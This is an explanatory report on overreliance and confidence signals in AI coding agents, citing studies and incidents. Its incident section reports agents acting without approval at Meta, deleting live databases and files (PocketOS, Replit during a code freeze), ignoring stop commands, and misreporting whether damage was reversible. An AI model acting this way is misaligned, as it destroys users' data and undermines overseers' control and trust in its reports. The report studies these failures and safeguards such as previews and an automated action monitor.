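Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Earlier research cited by Wu and colleagues found that people monitor automation less closely when they're busy with other tasks and pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times. Both conditions are common with coding agents, because a developer may be doing other work when the latest of many approval requests appears. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that checking defeats the purpose of saving time, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

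Careful checking takes time. The people who decided on all 18 actions in Yan's study took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user would spend more than two hours reading requests for each dangerous one. That's worthwhile if the command would delete a company's only copy of its customer database, but not if it would delete a temporary file. The user has to read the command to know which it would do.

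An assistant's earlier correct steps may do less to build trust than to preserve the trust people start with. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much people still relied on it. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence that the assistant was wrong.

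People got evidence of the assistant's accuracy only if they were shown the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, a consistently right assistant persuaded people 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the right one 38%. An earlier group had done about as well as guessing when choosing between the same pairs of answers, so participants had little chance of spotting bad advice on their own. The experiments didn't involve commands, but someone whose commands fail silently is in much the same position as the people who got no feedback.

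### When the consequences come later

A delay between a step and its consequences makes it harder to learn which advice was wrong. One participant in the experiment by Perry and colleagues was unsure about a detail of the encryption task and said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." In real work, a developer may never run the test, or may run it only after many other steps have built on the first. The developer then has to work out which step caused the problem, and is less likely to suspect the assistant's advice because its earlier advice worked.

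People can revise their opinions of an AI's help after longer experience with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices did hands-on laboratory work over several weeks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to believe it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced it would have helped. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the people with AI had become better at catching them.

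## What has happened when wrong instructions were carried out?

In most of the experiments described so far, a mistake cost participants at most a few cents. Outside the experiments, people have lost files and databases, or exposed private data, after a person or an agent carried out a wrong instruction. Nearly all public information about these cases comes from the people affected or the companies involved, and the only source for one case is a deleted forum post. The accounts usually make clear what happened, but often not why.

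### Faulty advice on a forum at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze it. According to The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), the agent should have shown its answer only to that engineer, but it posted the answer on the forum without asking for approval.

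An AI agent at Meta gave a wrong answer, and an employee acted on it. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says this was the employee who had asked the question. For about two hours, engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Futurism reports that Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled," and a source told The Information that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the access.

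The false belief was that the recommended action was safe. The only public description of the advice is that it contained "inaccurate information", so outsiders can't judge how confidently the agent worded it. But a direct answer to a technical question, posted where employees go for help from colleagues, may itself have suggested that someone had considered the matter.

Meta's spokesperson, whom The Verge names as Clayton, put the responsibility on people. Clayton said the employee knew the poster was a bot, citing a footer that identified it as one and the employee's own reply in the thread. Clayton added that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that the incident wouldn't have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had known better or done "other checks."

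Clayton is probably right about the checks, though the statement doesn't specify what they would have been. The footer is a weaker defense. It showed who had written the advice, but the same footer would presumably appear under a correct answer, so readers couldn't use it to decide which answers to check. An assistant that gives every command 60% confidence has the same weakness.

The claim that the agent took no other action also leaves out the unapproved post, which let the employee see the advice before the first engineer could review it. That review might not have changed anything, since The Verge says it's unclear whether the engineer planned to post the answer anyway.

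Bad advice wasn't the only cause of the breach. Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues, according to Engadget. Some Slashdot readers asked how one employee could expose so much data by following a suggestion. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no special access to cause the breach, only a person who trusted its output. Restricting an agent's permissions would not have stopped the employee from trusting its advice.

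### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gemini CLI is Google's tool for running its Gemini models as an agent from a command line. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying it out on a Windows computer and comparing it with Claude Code. AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarizes the account Gupta published afterwards. More of the session appears in a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, where programmers quoted the commands and argued about them. Together they give this sequence:

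1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there to "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in. It proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
3. It used `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, to make `..\anuraag_xyz project`. The two dots stand for the folder one level up, so the new folder would sit beside the current one. According to Gupta, this command failed and the agent didn't notice.
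4. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder, but not for its subfolders.
5. It found the subfolders still in place and tried to move them separately.
6. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the changes. The agent looked for the files, failed to find them and said that it had lost the data.

Gupta's explanation of the loss depends on the fact that `move` can also rename files. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes into it. If nothing with that name exists, `move` gives the file that name. Suppose the current folder holds `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, and the new folder, "anuraag_xyz project", was never created. Moving `a.txt` there renames it to "anuraag_xyz project". If `b.txt` then gets the same name, it replaces the first file, and `c.txt` replaces the second. Only the contents of `c.txt`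 survive, although each move may have appeared to succeed.

This explanation is plausible, but it may be wrong. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line works and had prepared the analysis with the help of AI. Several programmers in the discussion disputed his explanation. One said that Windows refuses to move several files to a destination that isn't a folder and prints an error. Another said that Windows would have created the missing folder. A third said that overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but that the output showed no such file. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script (a file of commands that run in sequence). The agent may have run its commands that way, but nobody in the discussion established that it did.

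One commenter suspected that the agent had moved the files correctly, then lost track of the destination and searched for the new folder in the wrong place. If so, the agent was wrong about the folder's location, not its existence. The AI-assisted account of the incident may therefore include errors about the commands.

In all of these versions, the agent acted without confirming that the destination existed. Listing the new folder before the move would have shown whether it was there, and listing it again afterwards would have shown whether the files had arrived. But the agent also told Gupta that it could see only files inside the project folder. If that was true, it couldn't check the destination, and so had good reason not to move the only copy of any file there. Because one step was reported as successful, the problem went unnoticed in the next, and Gupta first learned of it when he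 couldn't find the folder.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with a single request to Railway, the cloud company that stored them. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

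The agent reportedly assumed that the deletion would affect only a test environment, a separate copy of a system where mistakes don't reach customers. The request might have been reasonable if the target had been test data, but the agent didn't check which system the data belonged to before deleting it. Nothing would have looked wrong afterwards, because a storage service can report a successful deletion whether or not the user meant to delete that database.

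Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said customers had lost reservations and new signups. Some rental companies couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Crane made these statements while the company was still documenting the damage, so they are better evidence of the disruption than of how much data was permanently lost.

In a post on X, Crane also blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building the protections to make those connections safe. The loss of the backups supports this view, because a backup that can be deleted in the same request as the original protects against a failed disk but not against a mistaken deletion.

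### A test folder that led to live files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the deletion as alleged. SC Media UK's later *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* cites TechRadar, so it doesn't confirm the story independently.

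The agent was repairing software that analyzes historical stock option prices. It completed most of its tasks, but one required it to rebuild a test environment that contained Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but redirects programs to another folder. For example, `C:\test\prices` might be a junction that leads to `C:\live\prices`. A developer might set this up so that tests can use a large dataset without copying it.

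When a program deletes such a test folder, it can remove the junction itself without touching the live files. If it instead treats the junction as an ordinary folder and deletes everything inside, it destroys the live files. According to SC Media UK, the agent mistook the junctions for real folders and followed them into the developer's working files.

The files' apparent location was misleading. Every file the agent reached through a junction would have had a path beginning with the name of the test folder, so the list of files to delete could have looked entirely appropriate. Someone who knew to check for junctions could do so easily, because the Windows `dir` command labels them differently from ordinary folders. A person who approved "delete the test folder" without checking would have made the same mistake.

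The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, so the developer couldn't recover earlier versions of the files. Reddit users criticized the developer for not keeping a copy on another machine. Git usually makes it easy to reverse an agent's changes, but only if the agent hasn't damaged the repository.

The deletion removed about 470 files a second, so the developer had little chance to intervene. Someone who noticed the problem after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000 files. Experienced users of Claude Code tend to interrupt when something looks wrong, but that offers little protection against a deletion that takes 103 seconds, and even less against one that takes nine seconds.

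### Wrong about the repair

An agent can also be wrong about whether its damage is reversible. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, an online coding service, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable."

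The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier state, couldn't bring it back. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*. The agent had deleted the database against an instruction, but its claim about the rollback was the kind of overconfident wrong answer an assistant might give anyone. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on recoverable data.

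Vanlightly's *Remediation* groups the Replit and Gemini cases together because both agents caused damage and then failed to repair it. Programmers in the Hacker News discussion described smaller examples. GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, garbled one user's file, then said it would delete the file and recreate it from memory. It deleted the file on the mistaken assumption that it could restore it, but the text it was working from no longer included enough of the original.

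In a luckier case, another programmer reported that Claude accidentally deleted a file, acknowledged the mistake without prompting and ran an undo command. The programmer thought it was the wrong command for the situation. It worked only because Claude had just saved the project's state, as it had been instructed to do after every command. Someone who saw only the final result might have thought Claude had recovered the file through skill.

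### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Several of these agents wrote dramatic admissions of guilt. Gemini wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," and referred to its "gross incompetence." The Replit agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part." According to the headline about PocketOS, its agent said it had violated every principle it was given. News reports often present such statements as the agent's explanation of what it did.

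When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model writes a new answer based on the text in front of it. That text usually includes the earlier commands and their output, which makes some of the answer useful. But it doesn't include a record of the computation that led the model to choose those commands, so the model can give a reason that fits the events but had nothing to do with the choice.

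One programmer in the Hacker News discussion suggested writing a false history in which the model has done something strange, then asking the model why it did it. In that programmer's experience, the model will offer excuses, such as having forgotten a fact, for actions that never took place. This is a forum comment, not a controlled experiment, but it illustrates why a convincing explanation doesn't show that the model knows the cause of its actions.

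The wording of a question may also affect the agent's answer. "Why did you ignore my instructions?" assumes that the agent ignored them, much as asking which Hugo option shows the build time assumes that one exists. An agent that tends to accept the user's assumptions may say it ignored an instruction when it actually misread it, never received it, or got a misleading reply from a tool. These problems need different fixes, so a wrong explanation can lead the user to choose the wrong one.

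The incidents themselves give reasons to doubt the assistants' accounts of them. The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback around the time it admitted its mistake. Gemini's explanation that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" was only a guess, and the programmers who examined the session disagreed about whether it was right. Gemini also said both that the files had gone to an unknown location, which would leave some hope of finding them, and that it had lost them.

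A confession can still help an investigator decide where to look. Another programmer in the discussion argued that an agent can read a long session much faster than a person, and may have information that the user's screen doesn't show. For instance, some tools cut off a command's output or fail to tell the agent that a command failed. If an agent says it never saw an error message, the user can check whether the tool passed one on. GPT-6 Astra's results on coding reports showed that models can be good at comparing a claim with a record. But the record can only show which database the PocketOS agent deleted and whether it checked first, so it is much harder to confirm what the agent assumed about the test environment.

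### Disobedience, permissions and backups

Some of this damage had causes other than a wrong belief. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, described how an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails despite instructions not to and ignored commands to stop, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. An agent could do that even if it correctly judged what each deletion would do. The Replit agent had also been told to change nothing, so more doubt about the database would not necessarily have stopped it.

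Many users let an agent act without asking permission. A Claude Code user named Grigorev told Fortune (2026) that he hoped people would learn from his mistakes and add safeguards. He also said AI assistants were great and saved a lot of time. Users like him may reasonably want to keep the agent but restrict what it can access.

One way to separate the causes is to ask what would have happened if just one thing had been different. The answers below are inferences from the public accounts.

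| Incident | If someone had doubted the step and checked it | If the agent had had less access | If a separate backup had existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Probably no exposure | The agent couldn't have posted, but the engineer might have passed on the advice | No help, because a backup can't undo exposure |
| Gemini CLI | Probably no loss | Little help unless the agent could not move files at all | Files recoverable |
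| PocketOS | Probably no loss | No loss if the agent could reach only test data | Most data recoverable |
| Windows junctions | Probably no loss | No loss if the agent could not delete live files | Most files and their history recoverable |
| Replit | Uncertain, because the agent had instructions to change nothing | No loss if the agent could only read live data | The rollback did restore the data |

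A programmer in the discussion made the same point about access in the Gemini case. Confining an agent to one project folder doesn't protect the files in that folder, which were the ones Gupta had asked Gemini to move.

The table also shows that these incidents were more than backup failures. A good backup would have made three of them much less serious, but the agent would still have been wrong, and the user would still have had to notice the loss before the backup expired or a newer copy replaced it. A user might miss the loss if an agent deleted only a few files instead of 48,000.

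### From incidents to rates

None of these reports can show how often agents destroy data, because the number of public cases also depends on how many commands agents run and what share of accidents become public. For example, five public cases could come from 50 million commands if one in a million does serious damage and 10% of those accidents become public. They could also come from 5 million commands if one in 10,000 does serious damage, a rate 100 times higher, and 1% of those accidents become public.

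Accidents also get more publicity when the user has poor backups. In the Hacker News discussion about Gupta's files, one programmer said that Claude had deleted a whole file when asked to remove one function. Another had seen the same thing the previous week after asking it to remove one test. A third watched Claude delete a folder of database code for a task that was already complete, and called it "not a big deal" because an earlier version was in Git. These accidents also began with a wrong action, but good backups kept them out of the news. Public cases therefore make poor backups look more closely connected with agents' mistakes than they may be.

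Even when an accident is public, people can disagree about whether an agent caused it. Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour outage involving its coding agent, Kiro. The Decoder says that changes made by an agent contributed to the outage, while Engadget says that Kiro's involvement was apparently a coincidence. Futurism attributes at least two of the division's outages to erroneous changes by Kiro. A count of incidents would therefore depend on which account was used. The AI Incident Database entry on Gupta's files lists one news report, which relies on Gupta's own post.

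Surveys reach people whose accidents never made the news, but they have other limits. ITPro cites research by SailPoint, which sells access-management software, in which 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorized systems and 32% said agents had downloaded inappropriate data. These are shares of respondents, so an organization whose agent made one mistake in a million actions counts the same as one whose agent makes mistakes every day. The figures also don't distinguish agents that misunderstood their permissions from agents that had too many.

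The incidents also don't show that people would do better with the same access. Clayton pointed out that a human could have posted the same bad advice at Meta, and a Slashdot reader argued that nobody would have said an employee who did so had gone rogue. People also delete the wrong database. The Verge's account suggests that a person might have tested the advice more before sharing it, which is reasonable, but neither it nor Meta offers a comparison. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands doesn't provide one either, because it measured how well people catch an agent's mistakes, not how often they make their own. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same jobs and permissions and count damage per completed job, since counting it per hour would make agents look worse just for doing more in an hour.

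## What makes confidence signals more accurate or less misleading?

In most of the incidents above, a short check would probably have prevented the loss, but nothing showed the user which step to check. Developers can train a model to state more accurate confidence, have it supply evidence with its answers, or change how an interface presents risky steps. Researchers have measured benefits from some of these changes, though rarely on terminal commands.

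### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, regardless of its stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model output a confidence q, from 0 to 1, with each answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

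Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. On average, it earns

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.21 for stating 99%, and 0.27 for stating 30%.

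When the model states its confidence honestly, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties don't have this property. The logarithmic penalty, a standard alternative, is −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, then gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

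Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so that it would often have good reason to be unsure. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, in that order.

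| Training reward | HotpotQA | Average of six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and greatly reduced the calibration error. But the trained model was only about 0.1 better than one that always stated 62%, by the skill score described earlier. Its AUROC still rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so its confidence contained some information about which answers were right.

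On the six unfamiliar tests, ordinary training made calibration worse than in the base model. The new reward improved calibration, but confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. A developer who trained an assistant this way on trivia could not assume its confidence in commands would be accurate.

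As part of the method, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. Asking the model trained only on right answers for this analysis lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. Asking an ordinary assistant to "consider what could be wrong" is therefore likely to help much less than training it this way.

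This study did not include training a model on commands. Such training would require a test of whether each command worked. If the test only detected error messages, the reward would make the model more confident in commands that fail silently.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that the reward also gives an answer with 0% confidence a score of 0 whether it is right or wrong, which may make training less stable. In their alternative, every right answer earns at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, with extra points for justified confidence and a deduction for unjustified confidence. If the two adjustments have equal weight, a model still earns the most on average by stating the true probability that its answer is right. Training of this kind reduced ECE by up to 68% in small models that answered questions by searching a collection of documents.

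### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent needs to estimate whether a whole task will succeed, and a single step may be neither right nor wrong in itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state, with every action, the probability that the attempt would succeed. The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In each round of training, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. If an attempt failed, every probability the agent had stated during it was scored against zero, and the squared error reduced the reward for that step.

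Hathidara tried four versions of this reward, and all of them reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without lowering the agent's success rate of about 20%. Most of the reduction came from the agents learning that success was rare. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents' Brier scores (0.044 to 0.054) were about what they would have been if the agents had always given that 6% as their confidence.

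The better evidence comes from the first three steps of each attempt, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 before training to between 0.74 and 0.79 afterwards. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and 56 to 66% afterwards. A control agent that Hathidara rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format showed no such gain.

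These figures combine an agent's ability to recognize that a task is too hard for it with its ability to notice that one attempt at a task is going worse than another. To separate the two, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC for this comparison was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. The agent had learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but apparently not to tell which attempts at a given task would fail.

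The change was clearest at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback. On all 64 tasks checked, the untrained agent gave a confidence of exactly 50%. After training, its first estimates separated the tasks somewhat (AUROC 0.64 to 0.70).

The training method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step of that task, including the first, and the agent has no successful attempt from which to learn what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. But the comparison within tasks is also weak evidence and could have missed a modest gain, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

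In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent's success rate rose from 15% to 26%. Its ability to distinguish attempts at the same game also improved in the first three steps and then faded. But after training, the AUROC for those steps was only 0.51, about the same as guessing, and the format-only control reached 0.52, so the experiment can't show that the reward for accurate confidence caused the improvement.

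The result for WebShop, a simulated online store, was inconclusive. The agent succeeded in 0.9% of attempts before training and 1.6% afterwards, so only two or three tasks had both a success and a failure to compare. Training on recorded WebShop sessions had raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.85, but the test recordings contained only about 20 successful steps.

If the ALFWorld result holds for larger models and real work, such an agent could help a user decide which jobs to hand over. It would help less in deciding when to interrupt a job, a task on which the agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues also did poorly.

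### Documentation as evidence

An assistant can also look up a command's documentation before recommending it. *DocPrompting* (2022) tested this on shell commands with the early model Codex. When the researchers told Codex which command to use and left it to work out the options, 22% of its answers exactly matched the reference solution. Adding documentation raised this to 32%. Exact match is a strict standard because the researchers compared the text without running the commands, and two different commands can do the same thing.

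The benefit of looking up documentation depends on whether the model already knows the software and whether the search finds the right page. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, had GPT-4o write calls to cloud services. Documentation raised the share of valid calls to rarely used services from 39% to 48%. For common services, which the model already knew, documentation retrieved by a poor search tool reduced the share of valid calls by 39 percentage points. Looking up documentation only when the model had low confidence, or when its call did not appear in an index of real ones, raised GPT-4o's overall score by 8 points. The drop for common services fits the KU Leuven result, where automatically retrieved manual pages made models slightly worse at Bash.

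Giving a model the right documentation may not be enough to prevent wrong answers. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on programming interfaces that had changed and found that they fell back on memorized patterns even when the prompt contained the new documentation. Some also invented details, such as a rule called "genz-malek" for a function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing.

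Looking things up can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. Xuan and colleagues compared a small Qwen model's stated confidence on questions it answered wrongly both with and without tools. After the model was trained to use a search tool, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% to 95% on one set of factual questions and from 86% to 97% on another. Training to run Python code lowered confidence in wrong answers to math problems from 97% to between 87% and 89%.

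Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools, because search results are noisy while a program gives definite feedback. But the two tools were used for different subjects, which may explain some of the difference. And 87% is still very high confidence in a wrong answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources in question answering tended to increase people's reliance on right answers and reduce their reliance on wrong ones, which is better than most confidence signals do. But some participants also wrote that just having sources made an answer more credible, and one called their absence "a red flag." So a link can act as a confidence signal even for someone who never opens it.

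A source helps only if it supports the claim that matters. A link to the manual page for `log` would make ChatGPT's malware search look well researched, but the reader would need a source on how long macOS keeps log entries.

### Running the command and showing the result

A trial run can provide stronger evidence than a manual if it runs on a system like the user's. An assistant can copy the relevant files and settings to a sandbox (an isolated environment), run the command there and list what changed. For `rm * filename`, the list would show every deleted file, so the user wouldn't have to notice the extra space.

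The copy has to be complete and separate from the live files. A sandbox that lacks the Mac's log can't show how far back the log goes. A test folder with junctions to live files, like the one reported in September, isn't separate. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

The assistant also has to show a result that would look different if the command were wrong. For the malware search, that would be the date of the oldest log entry.

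Limited evidence suggests that seeing code's results helps people judge it. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, gave programmers an editor that continuously displayed the values inside a running program. They found that the editor could reduce both overreliance and unnecessary distrust, and that it made checking less mentally demanding for some tasks. They explain that people check more when checking takes less effort. The study had only 17 participants, and displaying values requires running the code, which is safer for a small Python function than for a command that changes files.

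A small model may need training to use a code tool before the tool makes its answers more accurate. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, the small Qwen model solved 63% of one set of math problems unaided, 49% when the researchers gave it access to Python without training it to use the tool, and 77% after they trained it.

### Highlighting doubtful code

If a model has some information about which parts of its code are doubtful, an interface can mark those parts for the user. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested two ways to choose what to mark. Thirty programmers each corrected three pieces of faulty code from Codex, taking up to ten minutes on each. One piece had no highlights, and another had highlights on the tokens the model had given the lowest probability.

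For the third, the researchers first watched other programmers fix the same code, then highlighted the tokens those programmers tended to change. The table gives the averages.

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no measurable benefit over plain code. Programmers finished significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones, but the speed advantage of edit-based highlights over plain code was only marginally significant. The differences in the number of tests passed could be due to chance.

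Token probability is a poor guide to errors because a model can be unsure for harmless reasons. In one task, the probability-based highlights marked the function's name, which could have been many things, but missed a "1" that should have been "−1". The edit-based highlights marked the error, but the researchers had built them from people's corrections of the same code. They show what good highlights might achieve, but an assistant writing a new command would have no such corrections.

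People may also have trusted the good highlights too much, assuming that unmarked code was correct. In one task, a programmer who changed only the highlighted parts would end up with code that passed all the provided tests but mishandled an unusual input. About as many people made this mistake with each kind of highlighting as without it, but those with the edit-based highlights submitted the faulty code sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes compared with 7.5 minutes for plain code. This is weak evidence, because only eight people made the mistake in total.

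Newer work confirms that a model's own probabilities miss many errors. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examined the tenth of each program's tokens with the lowest confidence. On one test, confidence in these tokens was slightly higher in correct programs than in incorrect ones. On another, it was substantially higher in the incorrect programs for two of the models. Many faulty programs therefore contain no low-confidence tokens to highlight.

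Some researchers are trying to find better signals. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) pairs incorrect programs with small repairs so that a system can estimate which lines and tokens will need changing. *HiLDe* (2025) keeps the highlights but adds alternatives and explains how each would change the program. It also gives more weight to alternatives that change what the code does, which should reduce highlighting of harmless choices such as names. In the command `rm * filename`, such a display might mark the `*` and explain that removing the space after it would delete far fewer files. This would help only if the model gave `rm *filename` a high enough probability for the display to offer it.

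### Asking people to think first

An interface can also make people slow down before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw each suggestion with an explanation, while others first faced an obstacle, such as a wait or a request to make their own choice.

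The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanations | 56% | 8% |
| AI with an obstacle | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who faced an obstacle followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw only explanations. The obstacle substantially reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did far better on those meals.

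The obstacles also had almost no effect on overall accuracy. If people caught more of the AI's errors but did no better on average, they must have rejected some of its good suggestions. The averages imply that, on the meals the AI got right, about 67% of people with an obstacle chose correctly, compared with 72% of those without one. Adding obstacles is worthwhile only when accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice, as with a command that deletes files. People also found the system with obstacles more complex.

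A newer experiment used multi-step plans, which are closer to procedural instructions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both and some did neither.

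People given questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend such questions. But the difference was significant only in comparison with people given what-if questions, not with those given no questions. When the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the direction of the result reversed, with people who examined assumptions less likely to give accurate feedback than those given no questions. The experiment doesn't establish that either kind of question helps people find errors in a plan.

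### Warnings that people will still read

If an assistant puts a warning on every command, users can't tell from the warnings which commands to check. Suppose 10 of its 100 commands fail, and it warns about only 20, including 7 of the 10 that fail. Commands with a warning then fail 35% of the time and those without one about 4% of the time, which gives users a reason to read the warnings.

Requests for permission have a similar problem, since people who see many of them tend to approve by habit. One solution is to ask only about actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's auto mode, the automated check that caught far more dangerous commands than testers did, works roughly this way. A second model examines each action and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks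 the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking for approval.

Whether a command is reversible can depend on the state of the system. In Git, `git reset --hard` discards changes that the user hasn't committed (saved to the project's history), so it does little harm if there are none. Auto mode therefore checks the state of the project before judging such a command, a step that a tired user may skip.

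Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The comparison wasn't controlled, since users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. A model also graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

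### Dry runs, previews and backups

When an interface asks for approval, it can show what the command would do. In a dry run, a program reports the changes it would make without making them. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that Git would delete. Many programs have no dry-run option, and an assistant may invent one. The user should confirm that the option exists, because a program that ignored an invented option would make the changes.

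Users can easily check a Bash deletion command instead of relying on the assistant's confidence. If they type `echo` before `rm * filename`, Bash prints the command with the file names filled in instead of running it. Someone who expected two names and sees 60 can tell that something is wrong without knowing how asterisks work.

A good preview has to show the facts the user's decision depends on. In the junction case, a list of paths would have looked harmless. A more useful preview would have given the number of files and their real location in the live project. For PocketOS, a useful preview would have named the database and shown that customers were using it.

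A preview can become outdated if another program changes the files before the real command runs. More importantly, a preview shows what a command will do, which may not be what the user needs. The 365-day log search changes nothing, so a preview of it would be correct but wouldn't help the user.

None of the experiments above measured how many mistakes previews prevent. The closest evidence is from Wu and colleagues, who found a correlation between inspecting exact code changes and reviewing destructive commands.

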